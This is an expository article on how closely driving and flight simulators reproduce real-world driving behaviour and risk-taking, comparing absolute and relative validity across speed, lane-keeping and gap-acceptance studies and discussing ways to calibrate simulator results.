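# Relative and absolute validity of driving and flight simulators as measures of risky behavior

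## What it means for a simulator to be valid

A driving simulator is a mock-up of a car, or just of its seat and controls, facing a screen that shows a road. A computer reads the driver's steering, braking and acceleration, calculates how a real car would respond and redraws the view to match. A flight simulator works the same way, with a mock-up of a cockpit. Traffic and aviation researchers use these machines to study how people drive and fly, especially in situations too dangerous to stage with real vehicles. The value of their results depends on the simulator's validity, which is how well behavior in the simulator matches behavior outside it.

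Suppose a driver averages 58 km/h in a simulator and 50 km/h on the real road that it copies. The simulator overestimates the driver's real speed by 8 km/h, but it may still help a highway engineer find out whether narrower lanes slow people down. If the simulator adds 8 km/h with both wide and narrow lanes, the error cancels when the engineer subtracts one speed from the other. The error doesn't cancel when an engineer uses the same simulator to estimate how many drivers will break a 55 km/h limit, and the estimate will be far too high.

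### Why researchers study risk in simulators

Simulator equipment varies widely. *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) used a fixed-base simulator, a stationary mock-up cabin with a real seat and steering wheel, surrounded by three flat screens. A moving-base simulator also tilts and shifts the driver. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) tested one at the carmaker Daimler, with a full-scale car mock-up inside a dome 7.5 meters across that rides on a sled along a 12.5-meter rail. Even this simulator reproduces only part of what a driver feels on the road. In one arrangement, it scaled sideways motion to 70 percent of its real strength and forward-and-backward motion to 18 percent.

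Armies trained people on simulators during the Second World War, and researchers began using them to study drivers in the early 1960s (Blana, 1996, *Driving simulator validation studies*). Simulators let researchers study dangerous situations, such as a drunk driver approaching a junction or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, without anyone getting hurt. Researchers can also repeat a scenario, meaning the scripted road, traffic and events, exactly for every participant. However, participants know that nobody can get hurt, so they may behave differently than they would in a real vehicle.

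### Absolute and relative validity

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982). Physical validity is how closely the equipment matches a real vehicle in the layout of the controls, the response of the car and the picture on the screen. Many researchers instead use the term fidelity for how closely the equipment and the scene resemble the real thing. Behavioral validity is how closely people's behavior in the simulator matches their behavior on the road. Anyone who relies on simulator results needs behavioral validity, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* describes the link between the two as "not straightforward".

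Behavioral validity can be absolute or relative. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure, such as mean speed, if it gives the same value as the real road. It has relative validity if a change of condition moves the measure in the same direction in both places. Fernandes, Macedo and Bandeira (2023), in *Beyond Basics*, give the example of a study that compares sober and drunk drivers in a simulator and on the road. The simulator has relative validity if alcohol changes speed in a similar way in both settings, even if the speeds themselves differ.

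Blaauw's experiment took place at the Institute for Perception of TNO, a Dutch research organization. Inexperienced and experienced drivers had to control their speed and keep their lane on a straight road, both in the institute's fixed-base simulator and in an instrumented car, a real car fitted with sensors. For each task, the instructions sometimes specified how accurate drivers had to be and sometimes let them decide. Blaauw found good absolute and relative validity for speed control. For lane-keeping, only the relative validity was good. Drivers wandered more within the lane in the simulator. Blaauw attributed this to the simulator's lack of motion, which kept drivers from feeling the car drift sideways.

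That finding on lane-keeping applied to one simulator at one time. In an earlier comparison on a straight freeway, reported in *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp (1978) found that lane control in the simulator differed from real driving in both absolute and relative terms. They recommended making the simulator's dynamics more like the car's before running further comparisons with drivers. The 1982 simulator still used a scale model for its road scene. Blana reports that when Kappé and Korteling repeated the experiment in 1995 with computer-generated images, lane-keeping in the simulator no longer differed from lane-keeping on the road, for either novice or experienced drivers.

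In the 1982 results, performance in the simulator separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than performance in the real car did. The simulator seems to have reproduced the direction of the experience effect but made it stand out more than it does on the road. Whether that counts as relative validity depends on how much agreement the term requires.

### Four strengths of agreement

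Researchers have never agreed on what relative validity requires. Blaauw's original definition requires only that effects have the same order and direction in the simulator as in the real vehicle. Klüver and colleagues require the differences between conditions to be numerically identical, while Knapper and colleagues require the same direction and a comparable amplitude. Blana calls equal differences "absolute" validity, so a simulator in which people always drive 8 km/h faster than on the road would be absolutely valid by Blana's definition but only relatively valid by Klüver's.

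Symbols are safer than names here. Let S be the value in the simulator and R the value in the real setting, and take a driver who really does 50 km/h on a town street, 75 on a country road and 100 on a motorway. Four simulators, each agreeing with reality in a different way, might give these speeds:

| Relation | Town street | Country road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed, R | 50 | 75 | 100 |
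| S = R | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| S = R + a, with a = 8 | 58 | 83 | 108 |
| S = cR, with c = 1.16 | 58 | 87 | 116 |
| S merely rises with R | 58 | 64 | 110 |

If S = R, the simulator has absolute validity and its readings need no correction. If S = R + a, the simulated speeds are wrong but the differences between them are correct. Moving from the town street to the country road adds 25 km/h in both settings, although this is a 50 percent increase in the real speed and a 43 percent increase in the simulated one. If S = cR, the ratios are correct but the differences are wrong. The simulated speed rises from 58 to 87 km/h, which is the correct 50 percent increase, but the step is 29 km/h instead of 25. If S merely rises with R, the simulator ranks the roads correctly but does not reliably measure the differences in speed between them. In the last row, it shrinks the first step to 6 km/h and stretches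 the next to 46.

All three faulty simulators read 58 on the town street. A researcher who has compared simulator and road only on that street cannot tell which kind of error the simulator has, and so cannot predict its reading on the motorway. A simulator can preserve both differences and ratios between speeds only if it matches the road exactly, because R + a = cR holds at more than one speed only when a = 0 and c = 1.

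Percentages, such as the share of drivers who stop at a sign, are harder still to compare because they cannot exceed 100. If 95 percent of drivers stop on the road, the simulator figure cannot be 8 points higher. A constant offset or ratio between simulator and road can therefore hold over only part of the range.

Speeds in a simulator do not always differ from real speeds by a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. In the study by Knapper and colleagues, the 16 drivers averaged between 44 and 45 km/h on a real urban road with a limit of 50, and 51.6 km/h on the simulated version. On the motorway they averaged about 101 km/h in the real car and 104.3 km/h in the simulator. The simulator speeds were higher by roughly 7 km/h (15 percent) in town and 3 km/h (3 percent) on the motorway. The simulator preserved only the order of the speeds, which were higher on the motorway than in town.

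Statistical tests can miss differences between effects on the road and in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues also compared driving with a paper map and driving with a navigation system. With the map, mean speed was 2.5 km/h higher on the road and 0.7 km/h higher in the simulator. Because the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, they counted the result as evidence of relative validity. The result is fair support for a shared direction but weak support for a shared size, since a sample of 16 can easily miss a real difference and the effect on the road was more than three times the effect in the simulator. With very large samples, by contrast, differences too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. Blana complained that researchers who claimed absolute validity had not said how close the road and simulator values had to be.

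How strong the agreement needs to be depends on what the simulator is used for. Most simulator experiments compare conditions, and Klüver and colleagues note that relative validity is usually enough for these. But a carmaker that wants to know how many seconds of warning a driver needs before taking over from an automated system needs absolute validity, because the number of seconds itself must be right.

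### Where the real-world figure comes from

So far R has stood for the truth about real driving. In practice a researcher has to measure R, and every method adds its own distortion.

The most direct design puts the same people in both settings. Duncan's *Calibration trials of TRL driving simulator* describes British trials in which members of the public alternated between a real test track and a computer simulation of it, and 47 of them produced usable results in both. Because each driver is compared only with himself or herself, differences in skill or temperament between people cannot explain a gap between the settings, but the order of the drives can. Someone who has just driven a route knows its bends, and someone new to simulators is still getting used to the pedals. The usual remedy is to have half the drivers start in each setting, but practical constraints interfere. In the study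 by Knapper and colleagues, 12 of the 16 drove the real route first, and on the road drivers always used the navigation system before the map. Part of the 2.5 km/h may therefore reflect growing familiarity with the streets. The researchers found no order effect in their simulator data, but accepted that there could still have been one on the road.

Testing separate groups on the road and in the simulator avoids the problem of practice. Klüver and colleagues had 53 people drive a Mercedes on the road and put between 50 and 53 others in each of five simulators. With this design, researchers could mistake a difference between groups for a difference between settings, so they try to match the groups on traits that affect driving. In the Daimler study, the groups' average ages were all close to 50, and the share of women ranged from 26 percent in the road group to 38 percent in one of the simulator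 groups.

In both designs, the real drive is also an experiment. Klüver's road drivers had a professional driving instructor in the passenger seat and an experimenter behind them, and Knapper's had two observers in the car. People who know they are being watched may drive the way they think the observer wants. A test track is even more artificial, and Blana argues that data from an instrumented car on a track are far closer to simulator data than to the behavior of ordinary road users. If so, close agreement between simulator and track could mean little more than that two artificial settings resemble each other.

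Field observation avoids this by recording strangers, for example with roadside cameras, drones or sensors in the road surface. Blana cites Allen and colleagues, who suggested in 1991 that comparison with such data might be the highest form of validation. But the researcher does not know who these drivers are and cannot control the traffic they meet. The drivers may be younger than the volunteers in the simulator, late for work, or more familiar with the junction.

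The choice of real-world comparison can change how valid a simulator appears. Suppose a driver does 58 km/h in the simulator and 50 km/h on the same stretch of real road with an observer in the car, while other drivers pass at 56 km/h. The simulator speed is 8 km/h above the driver's observed speed but only 2 km/h above that of ordinary traffic, and the observer may account for much of the other 6 km/h. Blana quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans's distinction between driver performance, what a driver can do, and driver behavior, what a driver actually does. The choice of comparison matters more for risk-taking than for steering, because an observer probably has little influence on how well someone can hold a lane but may have a good deal on whether that person runs a red light. Blana, writing in 1996, knew of no study that had measured the observer's influence by comparing instrumented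 cars with ordinary traffic.

### Measures of risk

Speed is only a rough sign of risk, because a fast car on an empty road may endanger nobody. Studies of overtaking, turning and braking therefore often measure time.

A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic might let a 4-second gap go by and then take a 7-second one. The accepted gap is then 7 seconds. The critical gap is the length at which a driver switches from refusing gaps to accepting them, and for this driver it presumably lies between 4 and 7 seconds. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from many such choices. A shorter critical gap means a greater readiness to take risks. Accepted gaps are harder to interpret because they depend on the gaps available. On a quiet road nearly every gap is long, so even a reckless driver will accept long gaps. If a simulator has busier traffic than the real road, the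 same person will look bolder in the simulator.

Time to collision is the number of seconds left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. When one vehicle is directly behind another, it equals the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is closing. A car doing 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary truck 60 meters ahead has 3 seconds. If the truck is moving in the same direction at 15 meters per second, the distance closes at only 5 meters per second and the car has 12 seconds. The lowest value reached during a maneuver shows how close the driver came to a crash.

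Blana describes a braking study at TNO that used this minimum. In an earlier field experiment, the minimum that drivers accepted was the same at all approach speeds, but in the simulator it increased with approach speed. Because the simulator produced an effect that was absent in the field, even the weakest of the four relations did not hold for this measure.

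## First position: comparisons carry over, and that is enough

Some researchers hold that a simulator only has to get comparisons right, such as whether a painted line slows people down or a phone call distracts them. On this view, a constant error in the simulated speeds does not matter, because it cancels out of the comparison.

*Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real world* describes relative validity as a minimal requirement, because so many simulator studies look at the effect of a particular treatment. Supporters of the first position also treat it as sufficient. Knapper and colleagues attribute a cautious version of this view to the Swedish tunnel researcher Törnros, who wrote in 1998 that relative validity may be enough to draw conclusions about real roads, if researchers take care.

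### Why comparisons might be enough

Highway engineers who distrust simulators have to rely on road trials, which have their own faults. *Using the TRL driving simulator to evaluate traffic calming measures* (Lockwood, 1997) describes several that affect trials of traffic calming, which means signs, markings, humps and other measures that slow traffic. Highway authorities hesitate to install untested measures because residents may object. Once a scheme is in place, engineers can make only minor changes and cannot find out what another layout would have done. Different villages get different measures, so differences between the villages can affect any comparison of the measures. Speeds also typically vary by about 2 mph (3 km/h) for no obvious reason, even at sites where nothing has changed.

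A simulator avoids most of these problems. Jamson, Lai and Jamson (2010), in *Driving simulators for robust comparisons*, had 40 people drive through 20 speed-reducing treatments on urban and rural roads, and compared their driving with and without each one. Few real-world studies cover such a range with comparable measures.

Real speeds also differ from place to place, which limits the value of matching them in a simulator. Before any traffic calming, drivers entered the English village of Hermitage at an average of 40.7 mph and South Warnborough at 47 mph. An engineer planning a scheme for another village could not rely on either number. The effect of a measure may vary less between places. Lockwood tested this in the simulator by installing the signs and markings of a third village, Craven Arms, in Hermitage. They cut speed by 9.0 mph in Craven Arms and by 7.3 mph in Hermitage. The difference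 was not statistically significant, although with so few drivers Lockwood could easily have missed a real difference of 2 or 3 mph.

For this reason Lockwood did not think it essential for simulated speeds to match real ones, provided that the simulator ranked the measures correctly.

### Effects that held when levels did not

Törnros compared driving in a real road tunnel with driving in a simulated copy of it at VTI, the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. The 20 participants drove faster in the simulated tunnel. But when Törnros hid the speedometer reading, speed rose by a similar small amount in both tunnels, and the difference in speed between the lanes was similar too. Drivers kept somewhat closer to the nearest wall in the simulator. In both tunnels they left more room when that wall was on their left, the side they sat on. Törnros judged the absolute validity not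 quite satisfactory, especially for speed, and the relative validity good. This study is some of the best support for the first position because the speed effects were similar in size as well as direction.

At Monash University in Melbourne, by contrast, people generally drove more slowly in the simulator than on the road. *Perceptual Countermeasures* (Fildes, Godley and colleagues, 1997) examined whether the university's simulator was suitable for testing road markings that slow drivers down. The study used transverse rumble lines, centimeter-thick strips of anti-skid material that run across the lane before a hazard. Drivers see the lines and feel them through the car.

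One group of 24 people drove an instrumented car past treated and untreated sites in the Melbourne suburbs, and a different group of 24 drove past copies of the sites in the simulator. The sites were approaches to stop signs, roundabouts, left-hand curves and right-hand curves. The researchers recorded speed, braking and deceleration, and on the curves also lane position.

Speed agreed best between the road and the simulator. The lines had a similar pattern of effects on speed in both settings except at roundabouts, where the researchers blamed the mismatch on an unrealistic scene that made participants uncomfortable. Braking agreed at three of the four kinds of site, though people braked less in the simulator. Lane position showed no significant correlation, but drivers in both settings moved away from the centerline on treated curves. Deceleration agreed much less well, and at stop signs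 its pattern in the simulator was the opposite of the pattern on the road.

In 2002 Godley, Triggs and Fildes published an analysis of mean speed alone, with 24 drivers in the car and 20 in the simulator. It covered stop signs and curves but not roundabouts. They tested relative validity by checking whether the lines changed average speed in the same direction in both settings, and whether the effect grew and shrank in the same way as drivers approached the hazard. The simulator passed both tests, although its speeds did not match those in the car.

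On one part of their route, the 16 drivers in the study by Knapper and colleagues also answered questions over the phone, such as naming as many rivers as they could. They drove this part faster in the simulator than on the road under all four speed limits. Talking on the phone lowered their speed in both settings, although the reduction was statistically significant only where the limit was 80 or 100 km/h.

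For one measure, the number of wrong turns, the simulator matched the road in absolute level as well as in the effect of the navigation method. With a paper map, drivers made an average of 1.5 wrong turns on the road and 1.44 in the simulator. With a navigation system, they made almost none in either.

The evidence on phone calls is weaker than it looks. As with the maps, Knapper and colleagues accepted an effect as relatively valid unless its size differed significantly between road and simulator (p < 0.05). They therefore counted the effect on mean speed in the 50 km/h zone as relatively valid (p = 0.052) and the effect on the variability of speed in the 100 km/h zone as invalid (p = 0.049), although the evidence of a mismatch was almost identical. The phone calls also differed, because drivers used a hands-free phone on the road, with a pause in the middle of the questions, and a handheld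 phone without a pause in the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the effect on speed larger in the simulator.

Knapper and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies of speed. They credited 11 with relative validity but only one with unqualified absolute validity, and gave two others partial or tentative credit. They often had to infer the verdict from the published data. These results support the claim that effects carry over more often than levels do. But four studies showed neither kind of validity, so a researcher cannot assume that a new comparison will hold.

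### Effects can have the wrong size

In the Monash study, the lines slowed drivers in both settings, but much more in the simulator. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, for which the researchers did the work, reports average speed reductions of 2 percent on the road and 8 percent in the simulator. At 60 km/h, these would be cuts of 1.2 and 4.8 km/h.

Neither a constant ratio nor a constant offset between simulated and real speeds could plausibly explain this. A constant ratio would have left the percentage unchanged, and a constant offset could turn 2 percent into 8 only if simulated speeds were a quarter of real ones. The simulator therefore matched the road only in the direction of the effect, which is the weakest of the four levels of agreement.

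The researchers' main statistical test could not have detected this problem. They used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. The bureau describes it as a test of "no difference", but multiplying all the measurements in one set by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose the lines cut speed by 1, 2 and 3 km/h at three points on a real approach, and by 4, 8 and 12 km/h at the same points in the simulator. The correlation is perfect, even though every simulated effect is four times too large.

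The ratio of four may be imprecise. The two percentages are averages over several kinds of site and come from different groups of only 24 people, and the bureau gives no margin of error for them. Because the effect on the road was only 2 percent, a modest error in measuring it would change the ratio a great deal. Still, Fildes and colleagues describe the reductions as more pronounced in the simulator.

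A simulator can also make an effect too small. Romano, Godio and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles*, wanted equations that predict how truck drivers choose their speed. Eight professional drivers drove a simulated country road at VTI with bends of three different radii, and the researchers compared their speeds with log files from Volvo trucks in ordinary use. They described speed in a bend with the formula

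v = v₀ (R / 250)^δ

where R is the radius of the bend in meters, v₀ is the speed at a radius of 250 meters, and the exponent δ measures how strongly drivers adjust their speed to the bend. An exponent of 0.5 would mean that drivers always accept the same sideways acceleration. The researchers estimated 0.46 for the real trucks and 0.23 for the simulator.

By these numbers, when the radius shrinks from 250 to 125 meters, real trucks slow from 54.5 to about 40 km/h, while simulated trucks slow only from 60 to about 51. The sideways acceleration rises by about 6 percent on the road and 45 percent in the simulator. Drivers took tight bends more boldly in the simulator, so a researcher who used it to study the danger of sharp bends would underestimate how much drivers slow down for them. The simulator may not explain the whole difference. It had no other traffic and the same 70 km/h limit at every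 bend, whereas some of the sharp bends in the log files were probably in towns or near junctions, where trucks slow down for other reasons.

Romano and colleagues also write that absolute validity is "obviously not met in any driving simulator", however advanced its technology. They assert this without testing it, and their standard is very strict, since it requires drivers to respond exactly as they would in an identical real situation. Supporters of the first position might still welcome the claim, because it suggests that nobody should wait for a perfect match with real driving before using a simulator. But the study also shows the limits of that position, because the researchers needed a number to put into an equation and could not get one from the direction of the effect alone.

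### What a wrong size does to a decision

Road authorities often need numbers too. Philips and Morton (2015), in *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research*, note that designs that ignore driver behavior can lead to deaths, and can cost millions of dollars if engineers have to revise a road after building it. An authority deciding whether to pay for a marking has to weigh the number of crashes it would prevent against its price, and that number depends on how much the marking slows traffic.

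Suppose crashes at a junction cost the public $100,000 a year, and every 1 percent cut in speed prevents 3 percent of that cost. Rumble lines cost $10,000 a year to install and maintain. A plain painted version costs $2,000 and has half the effect on speed. The rumble lines have the effects the Monash researchers measured, and all the other figures are invented.

| Treatment | Source of the speed figure | Speed cut | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
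|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumble lines | Simulator | 8% | $24,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Rumble lines | Road | 2% | $6,000 | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| Painted lines | Simulator | 4% | $12,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Painted lines | Road | 1% | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

An authority that trusted the simulator would install rumble lines and lose $4,000 a year. At any price between $6,000 and $24,000, it would buy rumble lines that are not worth the money. It would also pass over painted lines, which are the better purchase. The simulator correctly ranks rumble lines above painted lines for slowing traffic, but the extra slowing on the real road is too small to justify the extra $8,000.

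Lockwood's results suggest that engineers could not correct simulated effects by dividing them by a fixed number, because the right number would vary even within one simulator. At Craven Arms, traffic calming cut speed by 8.5 mph both on the real road and in the simulator. At Hermitage, it cut speed by 0.7 mph on the road and 3.4 mph in the simulator, nearly five times as much.

The size of the effect also depended on how Lockwood arranged the drive. Full traffic calming at Craven Arms usually cut simulated speeds by about 10 mph, but only by about 5 mph for people who had just driven through several other versions of the same village. These drivers seem to have become less sensitive to the measures.

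### Choosing between designs

Supporters of the first position can reply that researchers should use the simulator only to pick the most promising design, and should take the figures for a cost-benefit calculation from a road trial of that design. Lockwood recommends using the simulator to rule out ineffective measures before trying them on public roads. If several markings cost about the same and the authority is going to install one of them anyway, it only needs to know which one slows traffic most.

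This is a good defense, but it requires more than most validation studies show. The Monash researchers showed that drivers go more slowly with rumble lines than without them, both in the simulator and on the road. But two markings could each slow traffic in both settings, with one working better in the simulator and the other working better on the road. To justify choosing between designs, researchers have to check that the designs rank in the same order in both settings.

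Lockwood compared the simulator's results with real speed reductions in three villages. The simulator correctly ranked Craven Arms, where the real scheme had worked very well, far ahead of Hermitage, where it had barely worked. It also correctly ranked South Warnborough between them, but only slightly ahead of Hermitage. Simulated speeds at the village entrance fell by 4.3 mph in South Warnborough and 3.4 mph in Hermitage, while real speeds fell by 5 and 0.7 mph. With 16 drivers, the simulator could not distinguish between options with more similar effects. When Lockwood tested three of the Craven Arms measures one at a time, average speeds at the village entrance were 29.9, 30.1 and 30.1 mph, and any of the three could have been useless or as effective as the whole scheme.

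Hermitage also shows that rejecting weak designs is harder than ranking them. The scheme there correctly ranked last in the simulator, but its simulated reduction of 3.4 mph was clearly statistically significant, so an engineer looking at that scheme alone would have concluded that it worked. Rejecting a design because its effect is too small requires a roughly correct estimate of that effect. Part of the mismatch may come from the road data, since drivers approached the real village at different speeds before and after the change. When Lockwood adjusted for approach speed, the reductions were 2.2 mph on the road and 3.2 mph in the simulator.

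A comparison can also fail because the simulator leaves out what makes the designs different. Drivers slowed down for simulated road humps about as much as they would for real ones, but the simulator gave them only a weak jolt. Lockwood suspected that the drivers slowed out of habit and would have driven the same way over a steeper hump. If so, the simulator couldn't be used to choose between two shapes of hump, even though it was right about humps in general.

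*Perceptual Countermeasures*, a second report from the Monash program (Godley, Fildes and colleagues, 1999), describes six simulator experiments, each with 24 to 36 people, on a wide range of markings and roadside features. Several of these seemed to reduce speed. The research team and road authorities then picked two for trials on real roads, at six intersections and six curves in Victoria and New South Wales. At the intersections they painted short lines along both edges of the lane over about the last 400 meters of the approach. At the curves they installed closely spaced posts that grew taller toward the middle of the bend, to make it look sharper.

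The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *On-Road Evaluation of Perceptual Countermeasures* (2004) describes the two treatments as "not uniformly effective". *Evaluation of Perceptual Countermeasure Treatments* (Macaulay, Tziotis and Fildes, 2002) reports that average speed had risen at four of the six treated curves within two months. After a year, it was significantly lower than before at only one of the 12 treated sites, an intersection with no comparison data. Six other sites did better than similar untreated sites, but only because speeds at the untreated sites had gone up.

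These trials were not a clean test of the simulator, because nobody drove simulated versions of the 12 sites. Most of the traffic was also local, and Macaulay and colleagues suggest that drivers who already know a road may take longer to respond to new markings because they are not looking for cues about its shape. The simulator may have correctly predicted how drivers respond to unfamiliar markings on an unfamiliar road, but the road authorities needed to know how people would respond on a road they drove every day.

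## Second position: real levels can be matched or recovered

Some researchers set a less strict standard for absolute validity than Romano and colleagues, asking only that average simulated and real values agree. Several report that their simulators meet this standard for some measures. If a simulator's speeds are wrong by a known amount, a researcher may still be able to correct them.

Some uses of simulators depend on matching or recovering real levels. Gemou (2013), in *Transferability of driver speed and lateral deviation measurable performance*, gives the example of choosing the threshold at which a driver assistance system warns the driver or takes over some control.

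### Where simulated and real speeds agree

Bella (2008), in *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, compared speeds at 11 sites on a road near Rome with the speeds of 40 people who drove a copy of it in a fixed-base simulator. At nine sites, the simulated and real speeds did not differ significantly. At the other two, people drove significantly faster in the simulator, averaging at least 94 km/h. Both sites were on undemanding stretches of road, and Bella suggested that drivers perceived the risk differently in the simulator.

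*Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica, 2023) describes two later studies that found a similar pattern. Llopis and colleagues (2016) found that average speeds were very similar below 90 km/h, but that simulated speeds were too high above that. Bassani and colleagues (2018) found that the gap between simulator and road grew with speed, and they also attributed it to a difference in perceived risk. One possible explanation is that a demanding road limits everyone's speed, because a driver who goes too fast leaves the lane even in a simulator. On an easy road, speed depends more on how much risk the driver is willing to take.

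Some of Bella's nine matches may not be close. Across the 11 sites, the average speed in the simulator was 1 to 12 km/h higher than on the real road, and a difference of several km/h may not be statistically significant in a sample of 40.

A simulator can also match real driving for one kind of vehicle but not another. Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Road Tunnel Behavioural Studies*, built a simulated copy of the Fréjus tunnel between France and Italy and compared driving in it with video from cameras at five points in the real tunnel. The 15 people who drove a simulated car matched the speeds of real cars, but the 20 professional drivers who drove a simulated truck were always slower than real trucks. Lane position matched for trucks but not for cars.

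The broadest support comes from Philips and Morton, who describe tests of four simulators with 167 people. The participants drove through simulated copies of roundabouts in Maryland and Arizona and of a road into a small town in Iowa, and the researchers compared their speeds with published roadside measurements. Mean speeds were generally similar. Philips and Morton conclude that a high-fidelity simulator with accurate scenery will produce speeds "quite comparable" to those on real roads. Researchers have also reported matches for the gaps that drivers accept in traffic and for speeds at an intersection, so absolute validity is not limited to one laboratory or one kind of road.

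### Correcting a known error

Speeds from a simulator at the Beijing University of Technology are promising candidates for correction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings*, report an earlier comparison with a real road. Drivers went about 24 km/h faster in the simulator, but the two sets of speeds had a correlation of 0.99.

Zhao and colleagues used the simulator to compare 17 combinations of signs and markings near schools, where the speed limit was 30 km/h. Average simulated speeds were above the limit for every design that included a speed limit sign, which they attributed to the known error. Correcting for this error could change the conclusion. A simulated average of 50 km/h suggests that drivers ignore the sign, but subtracting the 24 km/h error gives 26 km/h, which suggests that most obey it.

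Correlation does not measure errors of scale, as with the Monash rumble lines, so subtracting 24 km/h may not correct every speed. Suppose drivers average 40, 50 and 60 km/h on three real streets. One simulator gives 64, 74 and 84 km/h, and another gives 54, 74 and 94. Both sets of speeds correlate perfectly with the real ones and are 24 km/h too high on average. Subtracting 24 corrects the first set but changes the second to 30, 50 and 70, leaving errors of 10 km/h on two of the three streets. To choose the right correction, a researcher also needs to know how much the simulated speed rises for each extra km/h on the road.

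In 2010 Riener proposed a conversion matrix, a table that would list the correction for each measure at each level of simulator fidelity. Gemou began one for a single simulator, trying to work out corrections for many situations at once. The participants were 12 trainees without a license, 12 novices and 12 experienced drivers. All 36 drove on highways, rural roads and urban roads, both in the simulator and in an instrumented car. Half started in the simulator and half in the car.

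Gemou counted a driver as matching if the simulator value was within 15 percent of the same driver's value on the road. A group needed no correction if at least three-quarters of its drivers matched and the average deviation was no more than 20 percent. If a group failed, but at least three-quarters of its drivers erred in the same direction, Gemou shifted all their simulator values by the group's average error and repeated the test. These are the results for maximum speed when drivers chose their own pace:

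| Road | Trainees | Novices | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | No correction needed | Subtract 18 km/h | No correction needed |
| Rural | Subtract 13 km/h | No correction worked | No correction worked |
| Urban | No correction needed | Subtract 18 km/h | No correction needed |

The error in average highway speed was more consistent, as all three groups drove about 16 km/h too fast in the simulator. No correction worked for lane position.

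The matrix shows that a flat correction can sometimes bring most of a group close to its real speeds, but the individual entries are unreliable. Novices needed a correction of 18 km/h on highways while both less and more experienced drivers needed none, which is hard to explain. Chance could easily produce such a pattern with 12 people in each group, and Gemou estimated that a proper statistical test would need at least 27. Gemou also tested each correction on the same drivers who had supplied it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for new drivers. Gemou rejected more flexible corrections, which used a fitted line or curve, because they depended too heavily on the particular sample.

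Philips and Morton describe a different approach, based on a model in which drivers keep adjusting toward a desired speed that depends on how sharply the road bends. Researchers estimate the model's parameters separately for the simulator and the road, then use the ratio between them to convert simulated behavior into real behavior. If a parameter is 1.25 in the simulator and 1 on the road, for example, they multiply the simulator's value by 0.8. Because the model describes how drivers respond to bends, it might also predict their speed on unmeasured bends, which a flat correction cannot do. But the project had road speeds only at widely spaced points, which made the road parameters difficult to estimate.

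### What calibration needs

Calibration means correcting simulator values with a rule estimated from paired simulator and real-world data. The pairs can be values from the same drivers in both settings, as in Gemou's study, or average speeds at the same sites, as in Bella's. Good data of this kind are scarce. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lists the quality and availability of real-world data among the problems with simply claiming that a simulator is valid.

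The error also has to be stable, but it varies between simulators, so a correction from one can't be applied to another. *Assessment of Driving Simulators for Use in Longitudinal Vehicle Dynamics Evaluation* (2022) reports that 14 people drove about 5 mph (8 km/h) faster in a simulator than on the urban route it copied. Subtracting the 24 km/h correction from Beijing would turn that overestimate of 8 km/h into an underestimate of 16 km/h. *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* proposes a conversion factor for carsickness, which was milder in the simulator than in a real car, but notes that the factor probably depends on the simulator and how it scales down motion.

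Errors can also vary within one simulator. In the tests that Philips and Morton describe, people in the Federal Highway Administration's simulator drove substantially slower than real traffic at speeds below 50 km/h but faster than real traffic above that, so no single number could correct both errors. More complex scenery also cut speeds by about 8 km/h in some cases, particularly in the least realistic simulator on the road into the Iowa town. A researcher who adds buildings and trees to the scene after calibrating a simulator may have to calibrate it again.

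People may also differ in how the simulator affects them. Gemou found that, in lane position during free driving, some drivers behaved much the same in the simulator and on the road, while others behaved completely differently. Gemou suggested that some people may not have taken the simulated drive as seriously as the real one. Correcting for the average error then fails. If half the drivers keep to their real speed in the simulator and the other half go 20 km/h faster, subtracting the average error of 10 km/h makes every driver's speed wrong by 10 km/h.

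Even a stable rule is safe only within the range of conditions in which researchers have checked it. The Beijing group had compared its simulator with real roads on downhill stretches with straight sections and curves. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation Research of the Effects of Longitudinal Speed Reduction Markings*, then used it to study the tight connecting ramps between urban expressways. They claimed only relative validity for its speeds and acknowledged that they had not yet validated it for these ramps. The ramps had radii of only 50 to 100 meters, so the correction might be quite different there.

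This limit weakens the case for calibration in research on risk. Researchers have the fewest paired data for the dangerous situations in which they most need a simulator. They can calibrate a simulator on ordinary driving and assume that the same correction holds in an emergency, but they cannot directly check that assumption. As a partial remedy, Philips and Morton suggest recreating crashes and near-crashes recorded on real roads.

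### Small errors in speed, large errors in risk

A simulator can give a good estimate of average speed but a poor estimate of how many people drive dangerously fast. Suppose speeds on a real road follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 8 km/h. The standard deviation measures spread, and here about two-thirds of drivers go between 72 and 88 km/h. The table compares this road with two simulators. One raises every driver's speed by 5 km/h, and the other has the correct mean but too much spread.

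| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Above 90 km/h | Above 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 80 | 8 | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| Simulator with a higher mean | 85 | 8 | 26.6% | 3.0% |
| Simulator with a wider spread | 80 | 12 | 20.2% | 4.8% |

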